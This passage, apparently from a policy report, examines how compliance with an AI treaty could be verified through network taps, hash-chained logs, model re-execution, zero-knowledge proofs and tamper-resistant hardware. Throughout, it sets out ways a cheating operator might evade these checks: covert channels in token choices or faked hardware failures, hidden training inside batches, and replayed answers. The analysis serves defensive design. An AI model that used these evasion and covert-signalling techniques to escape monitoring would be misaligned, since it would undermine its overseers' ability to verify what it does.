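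Suppose the example server belongs to a pod of 300 accelerators. The accelerators exchange huge amounts of data with one another, but customers' questions and the model's answers travel over a separate, slower connection, the frontend link. Inspectors install a splitter on this link. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light continues along the link and the rest goes to a network tap, a device that the verifier supplies.

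A customer's question arrives in a stream of bytes that also contains other people's questions, file transfers and maintenance commands. The tap does not separate them. It hashes the stream a group of packets at a time, signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. The answer leaves over the same link, and the tap hashes it the same way.

The operator needs to be sure that the tap sends out nothing but hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the tap's output to compare with hashes computed from the original traffic. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen secrets, so both sides record when each hash arrives. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.

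Weeks later, the verifier may pick this request at random for an audit. The operator must then supply the recorded traffic, the manifest entry and the weights to an audit room inside the facility. The room contains at least three isolated computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer hashes the traffic and compares the result with the hashes the verifier already holds. It then runs the declared model on the question, compares its answer with the recorded one and checks that the treaty allows the model. The question and the weights never leave the facility. If all the computers agree, the room releases a minimal result, normally just the hashes it checked.

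If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, he fails the audit outright. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different answer, the verifier investigates, because the operator may have used other weights or there may have been a technical fault. The verifier also investigates if the computers disagree, and in that case the room releases nothing.

Running a large model takes fast accelerators, which the verifier may not trust even in the audit room. The verifier can therefore use its own simple computer to send the question to an untrusted accelerator while withholding the recorded answer. Because the accelerator has no answer to copy, it can match the recorded one only by doing the calculation.

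The verifier can also return to old records with better software, so a cheat has to worry about tests that nobody has written yet.

### What has to cross the tap

To replace the approved model from outside, the operator would have to bring in 400 GB through the frontend link. That would take eight seconds at an assumed speed of 400 gigabits a second. A 600-token answer is about 2.4 KB as plain text, so the transfer would involve as much data as about 170 million answers. The verifier would receive a burst of extra hashes and could challenge those first. If the operator had declared the transfer as a reload of the approved weights, the computers in the audit room could check it against the reference hash.

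If the other weights were already inside the perimeter, on a disk or in a neighbouring server's memory, nothing would cross the tap when the operator loaded them. The verifier therefore has to establish what is inside before the record begins, as inspectors measure fuel before sealing it. It could have the pod's memory wiped and the disks moved outside the perimeter. From then on, any model in the pod must either have crossed the tap or been trained inside the pod.

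To get much use from a model trained inside the pod, the operator would have to send out the new weights, or use them to serve customers and hope that nobody audited the answers. Gradients computed inside the pod for a model elsewhere would also have to leave, and they would cross the tap as traffic that no declared request explains.

He could try to send data past the tap by radio, by sound or through the power lines. According to *A System Overview*, such leaks probably can't all be stopped, but it is realistic to hold them below the range of kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out the example model would take about 100 years. An adapter with 4 billion numbers, at two bytes each, would take two years, and one with 400 million numbers would take 74 days. Limiting the leak rate therefore protects large models much better than it protects small changes to them.

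The check is harder because much of the traffic on a frontend link has nothing to do with running or training a model, and the working paper leaves open how far a treaty could require the operator to explain all of it. The basic equipment is familiar. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. A treaty would also need equipment that removes hidden signals from the packets' timing and headers, but researchers have built only prototypes.

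### Logs that expose deletions

The hashes are useful only if nobody can quietly remove some of them. A hash chain prevents this by making each entry depend on all the earlier ones:

chain value after entry n = SHA-256(chain value after entry n − 1, then entry n)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and the operator deletes entry 57. The chain value recorded after entry 58 no longer matches the entries before it. The operator can recompute every value from there to the end, because the calculation needs no secret key, but the last value will then differ from the one the verifier already has. By keeping that 32-byte value, the verifier can detect a change to any of the 1,000 entries.

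The chain alone cannot reveal that entries have been removed from its end. If the operator deletes the last three of 1,000 entries, the remaining 997 still form a valid chain. The verifier can detect the deletion with the same kind of counter that protects against rollback. If the counter goes up by one with each entry, it will still read 1,000.

In Cankaya's design, the hashes pass through the operator's equipment, so the operator could drop one before it reached the verifier. *A System Overview* suggests having the taps sign the roots of "Merkle mountain ranges", hash trees that grow as new entries arrive. Each new root covers all the earlier hashes, so the next root to reach the verifier would reveal that a hash was missing. The verifier would also need a signed root at fixed intervals, even when there was no traffic, to tell an idle network from a disconnected tap.

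However, a log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a technician runs a second cable around the tap, the traffic on that cable is never logged, so the chain is still valid and the counter is still correct. Inspectors have to find the cable by looking at the wiring, just as they would have to look at the vault itself to find the pipe duct that the operator left off the drawings.

### Running the model again

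Re-execution tests whether the declared weights produced a given answer to a given question. The simplest test is to run the model again and check for the same text, but the text can differ even if the weights are the same. Accelerators round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it.

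*TOPLOC* (2025) handles this by comparing some of the model's intermediate results approximately. The operator stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) later reported that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses minor changes, such as storing the weights in fewer bits. It also identified a more basic weakness, which is that a dishonest operator can write any text, run the approved model over it afterwards and store the intermediate results, which will match perfectly.

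Their own main method tests the choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and many systems then add random noise and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. If the operator uses an agreed seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise and work out how far the recorded token fell short of the best one:

gap = highest score with noise − recorded token's score with noise

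The gap is zero if both sides picked the same token. Rounding normally changes the choice only when tokens are nearly tied, so an honest run produces small gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high. It can check a whole recorded answer in one pass, often processing three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer did.

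Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched between operator and verifier. After 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect when a model's weights had been cut to 4 bits. A subtler change, storing only the model's temporary data in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, honest runs on different types of GPU varied so much that the test missed the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher setting for randomness. It detected those too when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator.

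The researchers allowed one false alarm in a hundred, which would be awkward under a treaty because 10,000 checks of honest work would produce about 100 false accusations. They also tested for cost-cutting and bugs but not for retraining. An adapter that changed the model's behaviour on a few rare topics might leave all its other answers unchanged, and the verifier would notice only by checking one of the affected answers.

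Tolerating small differences also makes it possible to hide messages in the output. If an operator could choose freely between two tokens at 2 per cent of positions, he could send one bit every 50 tokens. Sending the 0.8 GB adapter this way would take 320 billion tokens, which a company producing a trillion tokens a day would generate in about eight hours.

### Removing the numerical differences

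Experiments in Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) indicate that these differences are mostly not random. A calculation on Nvidia accelerators gave identical bits every time if Cankaya fixed the chip type, the exact weights, the software, the way the model was split between chips and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The exception was some software for compressed weights, which adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Of the fixed conditions, only the batch size changes while a model is running, and the operator can record it as one number per step.

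Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so an auditor doesn't need the operator's type of accelerator. In tests on a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced every intermediate value from four types of Nvidia accelerator for one kind of layer. For the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million values he compared. The program does not yet cover training or the mixture-of-experts design of most frontier models, in which each token uses only part of the weights.

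With exact matching, the verifier no longer needs a threshold, and the operator can keep a hash of one late intermediate result as evidence for the whole calculation before it. Checking also takes fairly little hardware. Cankaya estimates that re-executing 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least 30 including the work of imitating the chips. If one request in a thousand was false, those checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

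Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), an integer version of a language model produced the same hash on two processor families. But the operator would have to serve that version to customers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The audit room is the most sensitive part of the design, because the verifier's computer handles the operator's weights there. A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. The operator commits to the weights once, much as he would by publishing their hash. For each request the verifier challenges, the operator then computes a proof that these weights produce the given answer to that request. The verifier can check the proof without learning the weights.

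Roughly speaking, the operator turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations. The verifier combines them using random numbers that the operator could not predict, then checks the combination instead of each equation. If any equation is false, the combination will almost certainly be false too.

These proofs now take much less computation. *A System Overview* based its estimates on zkLLM, a system from 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve and mentioned checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. Two other systems appeared that month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system of the same name for models with public weights, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents one for unmodified commercial services. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026)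 proves only randomly chosen pieces of a calculation.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens on one A100 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens on one H100, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
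| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s of GPU time | Not yet proved |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 pieces, without a GPU | No |

FlashProve's model is about the size of the one in the example, though each token uses only 16 billion of its weights. Proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). With Sable, a proof costs 41 to 50 times as much as the answer, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Solberg calculates that Sable would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, which rules it out for most frontier models.

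Both systems prove calculations made with an integer version of the model. Sable's version gives the same most likely token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. A proof about the integer version does not verify an answer produced with the original, so the operator would have to serve the integer version.

#### How many proofs are enough

An operator can prove a random sample of its records instead of all of them. If n random checks all succeed, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the share of false records is below about 3/n, however many records there are. *A System Overview* applies this to a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day. With zkLLM, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could check about 9,400 windows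 of 1,024 tokens a day. Each check is smaller, since by default a proof covers only the token that follows the window, but the model is 30 times larger.

A share of 0.028 per cent still allows 4.8 million false requests a day. If those requests take up the same share of the computing, they would free about 56 accelerators for other work. At the speed assumed earlier for the H200, those accelerators would take 14 years to perform the 10^25 operations in the EU's rule. So the sampling is more than strict enough to rule out a large training run disguised as inference, but 56 accelerators could train adapters every day.

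Checking only some pieces of a single request gives weaker results. In Lim and Yong's test on the 70-billion-weight model, the operator commits to the values at the boundaries of all 163 pieces, then proves the two end pieces and three random ones. If one of the 161 middle pieces is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9 per cent, of checking it. If the operator cheated this way every time, it would take 160 audits to have a 95 per cent chance of checking a false piece at least once.

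*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves even more work by revealing only a sampled path through the model. Committing to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. However, the method reveals the weights along the path.

The random choice of which pieces to audit has to come after the record is final. Lim and Yong show that if a program derives the choice from the record itself, the operator can invent a false record, see which pieces he would have to prove, and try again until the false piece is not among them. With GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Cankaya's design avoids this because the verifier holds the hashes before it chooses what to audit.

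### Work that nobody declared

Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs both start from a declared request, so neither shows what else the accelerators did that day. Lim and Yong state that even proving every piece does not establish how much physical computation took place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes combining re-execution with accounting. Secure computers repeat a sample of the declared work to check that it is genuine, then add up how much computing all the declared work should have needed. Sensors such as power meters independently estimate how much computing the data centre did. If this estimate is much higher than the total for the declared work, some work was not declared.

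To make the totals agree, an operator could overstate how much computing his declared work needs. Suppose he declares software that uses 30 per cent of the accelerators' maximum speed and takes all day to answer the declared requests. If his real software reaches 40 per cent, he finishes in 18 hours and has six left for training. The verifier could time the declared software, but faster software that rounded in the same way would produce the same answers, so the answers would not reveal its use. The report lists estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution. According to the report, the method probably also requires separate trusted computers for the analysis.

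The same report treats network taps as another, largely independent layer of verification, and considers placing them between the accelerators, where they could pick up the exchange of gradients during training. *A System Overview* prefers the frontend link because the internal connections carry far more data and are expensive to monitor.

### Which gaps break the record

A camera outage of forty minutes leaves enough time to swap a fuel assembly, but at the assumed speed of 400 gigabits a second, a network tap need only fail for eight seconds for someone to bring in a whole model. Hashing the weights afterwards would not rule this out, because the extra model could be on a disk or in spare memory. The verifier would have to wipe the pod and start a new record, and even this could not recover any data that left during the gap.

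Losing the original traffic causes a different kind of gap. The verifier still has the hashes and knows exactly which period is missing, but nobody can audit that period. If a treaty excused such losses, the operator could deliberately lose traffic it didn't want examined. Treating each unexplained loss as a failed audit gives the operator a reason to keep reliable backups.

Other interruptions matter less, because only the tap, the perimeter and the operator's storage have to work continuously. If the verifier's line goes down but the tap keeps running and stores its signed hashes, the tap can send them later, just as an IAEA camera with its own memory can send its pictures later. If the audit room is unusable for a week, the verifier can audit that week's requests the following month.

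### Hidden work behind correct answers

A network tap records the data entering and leaving a pod but not the weights inside it, whereas a camera pointed at a fuel cask records the cask itself. An operator could answer every customer with the approved model, train an adapter on the same accelerators at night, and restore the approved weights by morning. Re-execution would confirm that every recorded answer was correct. To detect the training, the verifier would need the accounts of computing time, the memory challenges that Cankaya's design includes as an option, or a sign that the adapter has left the pod.

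An operator could also hide work inside a batch, for example by declaring eight requests but having the accelerators process sixteen and using the extra eight to generate training data. This usually changes the rounding in the declared answers, so re-running them with a batch size of eight would not reproduce them bit for bit. But in Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the results, so rounding can at best reveal how many there were. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, now uses software whose results do not depend on batch size at all. This makes honest answers easier to reproduce, but it also means rounding can no longer reveal extra requests, so a treaty might have to require software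 whose results do vary with batch size.

An operator could even fake the declared work. He could pose as a customer, send questions whose answers he had already computed in another data centre, and hide the answers in other traffic to the pod. The pod would only have to send them back, leaving its accelerators free to train. The answers would pass re-execution because the approved model did produce them, though on another machine. *A System Overview* mentions a possible defence, in which the server has to combine its intermediate results with fresh random numbers from the verifier as it works. A stored answer would not be enough then, because the operator could not have known the random numbers when he computed it.

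## Trusting the monitoring equipment and responding to alarms

An operator who can swap the network tap for a look-alike could have it hash only the traffic he wants the verifier to know about, so he doesn't need to fake customers' questions. Hash checks and memory challenges have the same weakness, because each relies on a particular device being connected in a particular place.

A digital signature shows that somebody used the tap's private key, but not that the key is still inside the tap or that the tap is still on the right cable. Without tampering with the tap, an operator could plug it into a link with little traffic and send the real traffic over another. Protected processors do not remove the problem. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted secrets from them with limited access to a server's motherboard and a module that cost less than 50 euros. Somebody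 therefore has to protect the equipment physically, with seals, cameras or guards.

### How the IAEA approves its equipment

According to the IAEA's current glossary, a new instrument must pass two stages before inspectors rely on it. Validation confirms that it has all the features its design calls for and works safely and securely. Components that have passed separately still need validation as a system, because a camera and a recorder that are each secure may not be secure once connected. Authorization then confirms that the instrument's results are good enough to support safeguards conclusions. This stage includes a vulnerability assessment, which is a search for weaknesses.

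In the field, the agency also needs authentication, which is assurance that data are genuine and came from a particular instrument. If someone compromises a component that holds the signing key, the agency can no longer base conclusions on that instrument's data, even if the data look normal.

According to Tolk and Zendel's *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), the agency's reviewers assume that the adversary is a state that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. The state can probably get a copy of the system to practise on, and it can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages. It can also reach everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including the cables. The agency therefore wants all instruments to authenticate data before the data leave the enclosure, as its cameras do. Engineers have found it expensive to add this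 protection to a finished design, and it may be impossible.

People often ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's equipment. Tolk and Zendel write that without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know". If an AI treaty began with unprotected devices, inspectors who found nothing wrong would not know whether anyone had tampered with the devices either.

### Sharing equipment with the operator

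The IAEA sometimes shares instruments with a plant's operator or a national inspectorate, because equipment for highly automated plants is expensive to duplicate. But an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, and can see its data, will find it easier to defeat. The agency therefore sets conditions for sharing and repeats the vulnerability assessment for the partners' planned use of the instrument.

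An accelerator that reports on its own weights is also shared equipment, but it meets few of these conditions:

| Question | Shared nuclear instrument | Accelerator reporting on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open it? | Nobody, unless an inspector is present | The operator's technicians |
| Who installs software updates? | The IAEA | The operator |
| Who controls access to the data? | The IAEA, which may never share some of them | The operator |
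| What attacker do the designers assume? | A state with free access to everything outside the enclosure | Someone who controls the software and connections but does not open the chip |

Tolk and Zendel want the operator to make his declaration before he sees the measurement. Otherwise, if a shared scale shows 1.98 kg for a can that holds 2.00 kg of plutonium, he can declare 1.98 kg and keep 20 grams. An AI operator should likewise have to declare what a server ran before he learns which minutes the verifier will audit.

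The IAEA may use data from an operator's untrusted equipment as additional information and check whether they are consistent with its other evidence. It may rely on the data more heavily if other measures can establish that they are authentic. By this standard, an AI accelerator's report on itself is only supporting evidence until someone protects the accelerator or checks the report independently.

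### Inspecting chips for tampering

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts nuclear inspection to this task. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and whatever monitoring features the treaty required. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching chips for examination. Inspectors would also use cameras to check for tampering in data centres, in storage and during transport, and could interview staff and collect tips. Baker counts these as three layers of defence. He offers the scheme to show that proven methods could work, but stops short of recommending it.

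Random inspection works well if an operator has to alter many chips to cheat. If 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in a data centre had been altered, inspectors would have to examine 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If only ten had been altered, they would have to examine about 20,600.

An inspector who picks an altered chip also has to recognise that it has been altered, which is much harder than comparing the pattern on a seal. Baker writes that states still have to prepare, among other things, inspection methods that are secure and affordable and that protect the owner's secrets.

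Cameras would have to monitor constant repairs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's experience of training a large model, that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. At that rate, 10,000 of the example servers would have about 38 failures a day. On camera, a technician fitting an altered part looks much like one fitting an unaltered one. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining a stock of spares in advance and keeping it under seal, but somebody would have to open that seal dozens of times a day, often enough that inspectors might as well be stationed on site.

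Baker is optimistic partly because of the nuclear record. He found no known major failure of the strongest inspection systems, although weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed secret facilities. However, this record would not include tampering that nobody noticed.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more cautious about relying on inspection alone. They expect that inspectors at a data centre would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training. They also warn that methods built into chips may need more research and that nobody yet knows how well some of them work in practice. They propose combining ten methods, from satellite images to whistleblowers, so that one can detect what another misses.

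### An enclosure that erases its keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring each AI chip with a second processor in the same secure enclosure. All the chip's data would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could also read part of the chip's internal state. It could combine records from thousands of devices and sign a statement that a model's training stayed below a computing limit, without revealing the amount used.

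If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the private keys, as in an anti-evidence seal. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a variant in which the device derives its key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Drilling a hole would change the measurements, so the device could no longer reproduce the key.

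Such enclosures already exist for small cryptographic processors, but an accelerator produces far more heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that cooling and fast data links have to cross the enclosure's wall, and every crossing is a possible way in. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), nobody had extensively tested anti-tamper techniques on the kind of chip that trains AI models. TamperSec, a company, is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible but think early versions may have to compromise on security.

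Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states design it together and justify every design choice, so that nobody can easily hide a weakness in it. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and testers would examine one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 100, the chance would be below 10 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device.

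The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. IAEA seals cannot shut down a reactor, and a state that accepted monitoring might still refuse a device that could let a rival switch off its data centres. A treaty meant only for verification can leave this feature out.

### Doing without a shared chip

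Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor, because they doubt that anyone can establish such trust against a capable state. A saboteur could alter the chemistry of a few transistors during manufacture or substitute a piece of silicon inside the package, and no later update would repair the chip. They cite *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which found that no single technique protects chips well enough and concluded that manufacturers should combine several layers of protection. Cankaya and colleagues concluded instead that it is better not to need a shared chip.

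In their design, each side trusts only its own electronics and checks the other's output through optical splitters. The operator's device forwards the tap's hashes at fixed times, so the tap cannot leak secrets through their timing. A splitter returns a copy of the forwarded hashes to the tap, which can confirm that the operator's device did not alter them. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones.

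Random numbers need more care. Some fields in a network packet must be unpredictable for security reasons, but whoever chose their values could use them to send hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides choose the values together:

1. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other a commitment, for example a hash, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. Both sides reveal their numbers.
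3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

If the operator's number begins with 1011 and the verifier's with 0110, the result begins with 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's.

The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. As of June 2026 they had only a software simulation, which cleaned packets at about 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical data-centre link. Other teams have built hardware that cleans packets at full speed, but they designed it for settings where everyone trusts the device.

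The two camps are more alike than they first appear, because Aarne and Petrie also consider using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, in a device that locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The camps differ more in what their devices can observe. A guarantee processor could check the weights in an accelerator's memory but requires new hardware, while a tap could go into existing data centres but can monitor only traffic.

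A tap does not remove the need for guards either, because someone still has to make sure that nobody adds a cable or a radio. Cankaya and colleagues leave that task to others.

Trust is also a problem for the audit room. Scher and Thiergart warn that any company in the supply chain could have introduced a vulnerability into the room's chips, and that building mutual confidence might take years of collaboration. They allow that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips were insecure.

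### Keeping the weights secret

The operator has as much reason to fear the verifier's devices as the verifier has to fear the operator's. Baker notes that states have accepted intrusive inspections before, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a device that leaks a model's weights gives a rival the finished model, whereas inspecting a missile base does not give a rival the missiles. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a scheme that is reasonable for data such as traffic patterns may be impractical for state secrets.

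An operator would therefore probably insist that any device that has handled his data stay in the building. The verifier could then not take these devices away for examination, as IAEA inspectors do when they carry metal seals back to Vienna. The two sides could instead do more of the examination before installation. Suppose the verifier delivers 20 identical taps, and the operator picks ten at random to take apart and installs the rest. If the verifier had hidden a transmitter in two of the 20, the operator would have a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming he recognised a transmitter when he saw it. Once the other ten are in place, the verifier needs seals and cameras to show that the operator has not altered them.

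Secrecy also makes alarms harder to investigate. When a nuclear measurement looks wrong, an inspector can usually measure the item again herself, but a verifier whose hash check fails is not allowed to look at the weights. She has to send them to the audit room and wait for an answer that gives minimal detail.

### Fourteen alarms a day

A verifier that checks the weights on a data centre's 10,000 servers every minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If servers with unchanged weights fail one check in a million, the verifier gets about 14 false alarms a day, or 5,300 a year. If each alarm took one inspector a day to investigate, this one data centre would need more than a third as many days of inspectors' time as the IAEA's inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

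The IAEA chooses its false-alarm rate before it tests whether nuclear material is missing, usually a small value such as 1 per cent. At that rate, a plant with one such test a year would have an average of one false alarm a century. The same rate per check would give the data centre 144,000 false alarms a day. For the chance of even one false alarm in a year to stay at or below 1 per cent, honest servers could fail no more than about two checks in a trillion. That would be hard to achieve with hardware that breaks down dozens of times a day.

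A treaty therefore has to avoid treating every alarm as an accusation, and the pattern of alarms can help inspectors tell cheating from chance failures. If an operator trained a forbidden model on 100 servers for an hour and could not restore the approved weights in time for the checks, 6,000 checks would fail. Chance failures across the whole data centre would average fewer than one an hour. Software could handle most isolated alarms, leaving inspectors to investigate the clusters. Inspectors should also investigate a few isolated alarms at random, since an operator who knew how many alarms would trigger an investigation could stay just below that number.

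Repeating the check cannot clear an alarm, because the operator could restore the original weights before the second check. The server should instead stop and preserve the memory that failed the check for examination in the audit room. If the operator restarts the server and the evidence disappears, the alarm should count as unexplained.

### Settling what happened in the past

The IAEA can ultimately resolve an anomaly by measuring the material, but nobody can measure a server's past computations, so the verifier has to rely on records that existed before the alarm.

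Suppose a server passes its check at 14:06, fails at 14:07 and passes again at 14:08. Staff in the audit room could re-run all the work the operator declared for those two minutes and compare the results with the recorded traffic. They could also work out whether the declared work would have kept the server busy the whole time, and power readings would give an independent estimate of how busy it was. If the accelerators logged their last write, the log would show whether anyone had changed the weights. Together, these records are the closest substitute for a new measurement, but nobody can fill a gap in them afterwards.

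Where the records do not settle the matter, the verifier can calculate an upper bound on the possible harm, as it can for a gap in monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, the server could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations in two minutes. Even if two minutes of training had taken place during every one of the year's 5,300 alarms, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the 10^25 in the EU's rule. A treaty aimed only at large training runs could therefore tolerate isolated unexplained alarms, up to a yearly limit, but a treaty that also prohibited adapters could not. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot pass the checks by restoring the weights at the last moment.

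### Fault, sabotage or cheating

Proof that the weights changed doesn't establish who changed them. The cause could be a government order, a careless technician or an outside hacker. The verifier's own device could also be faulty. The verifier could also invent an alarm to get a closer look at a competitor's model, so the operator needs its own copy of every challenge and answer.

Baker thinks attribution is plausible because investigators could trace a violation to a particular facility, its owner and its host state. This identifies who has to explain the violation, though not necessarily who is guilty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a guilty party might refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. The verifier would then not have to prove what the server had computed. Iran's case shows the limits of such a rule, because the IAEA's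 Board found Iran non-compliant but inspectors still do not know where the uranium is.

People may provide better evidence of intent than machines. The same report counts whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of its six largely independent layers of verification. A technician who was ordered to load a different model could tell investigators that the mismatch was deliberate. How well this works depends on how many people the operator needs in order to cheat and how loyal they are. But these human layers require little new technology, whereas many of the technical layers do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

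Because breakdowns are normal, an operator can also fake them to send information secretly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that he could send about 13 bits by choosing where a fake hardware failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. With 96 failures a day, he could send roughly 1,000 bits, far too few to smuggle out a model but enough to report the result of a secret experiment. They suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates, or having the monitoring equipment add fake failures of its own to obscure the signal. To recognise a suspicious rate, the two sides would first have to agree on a normal one, so they would need a trial period to record failures and false alarms before any of them carries a penalty.
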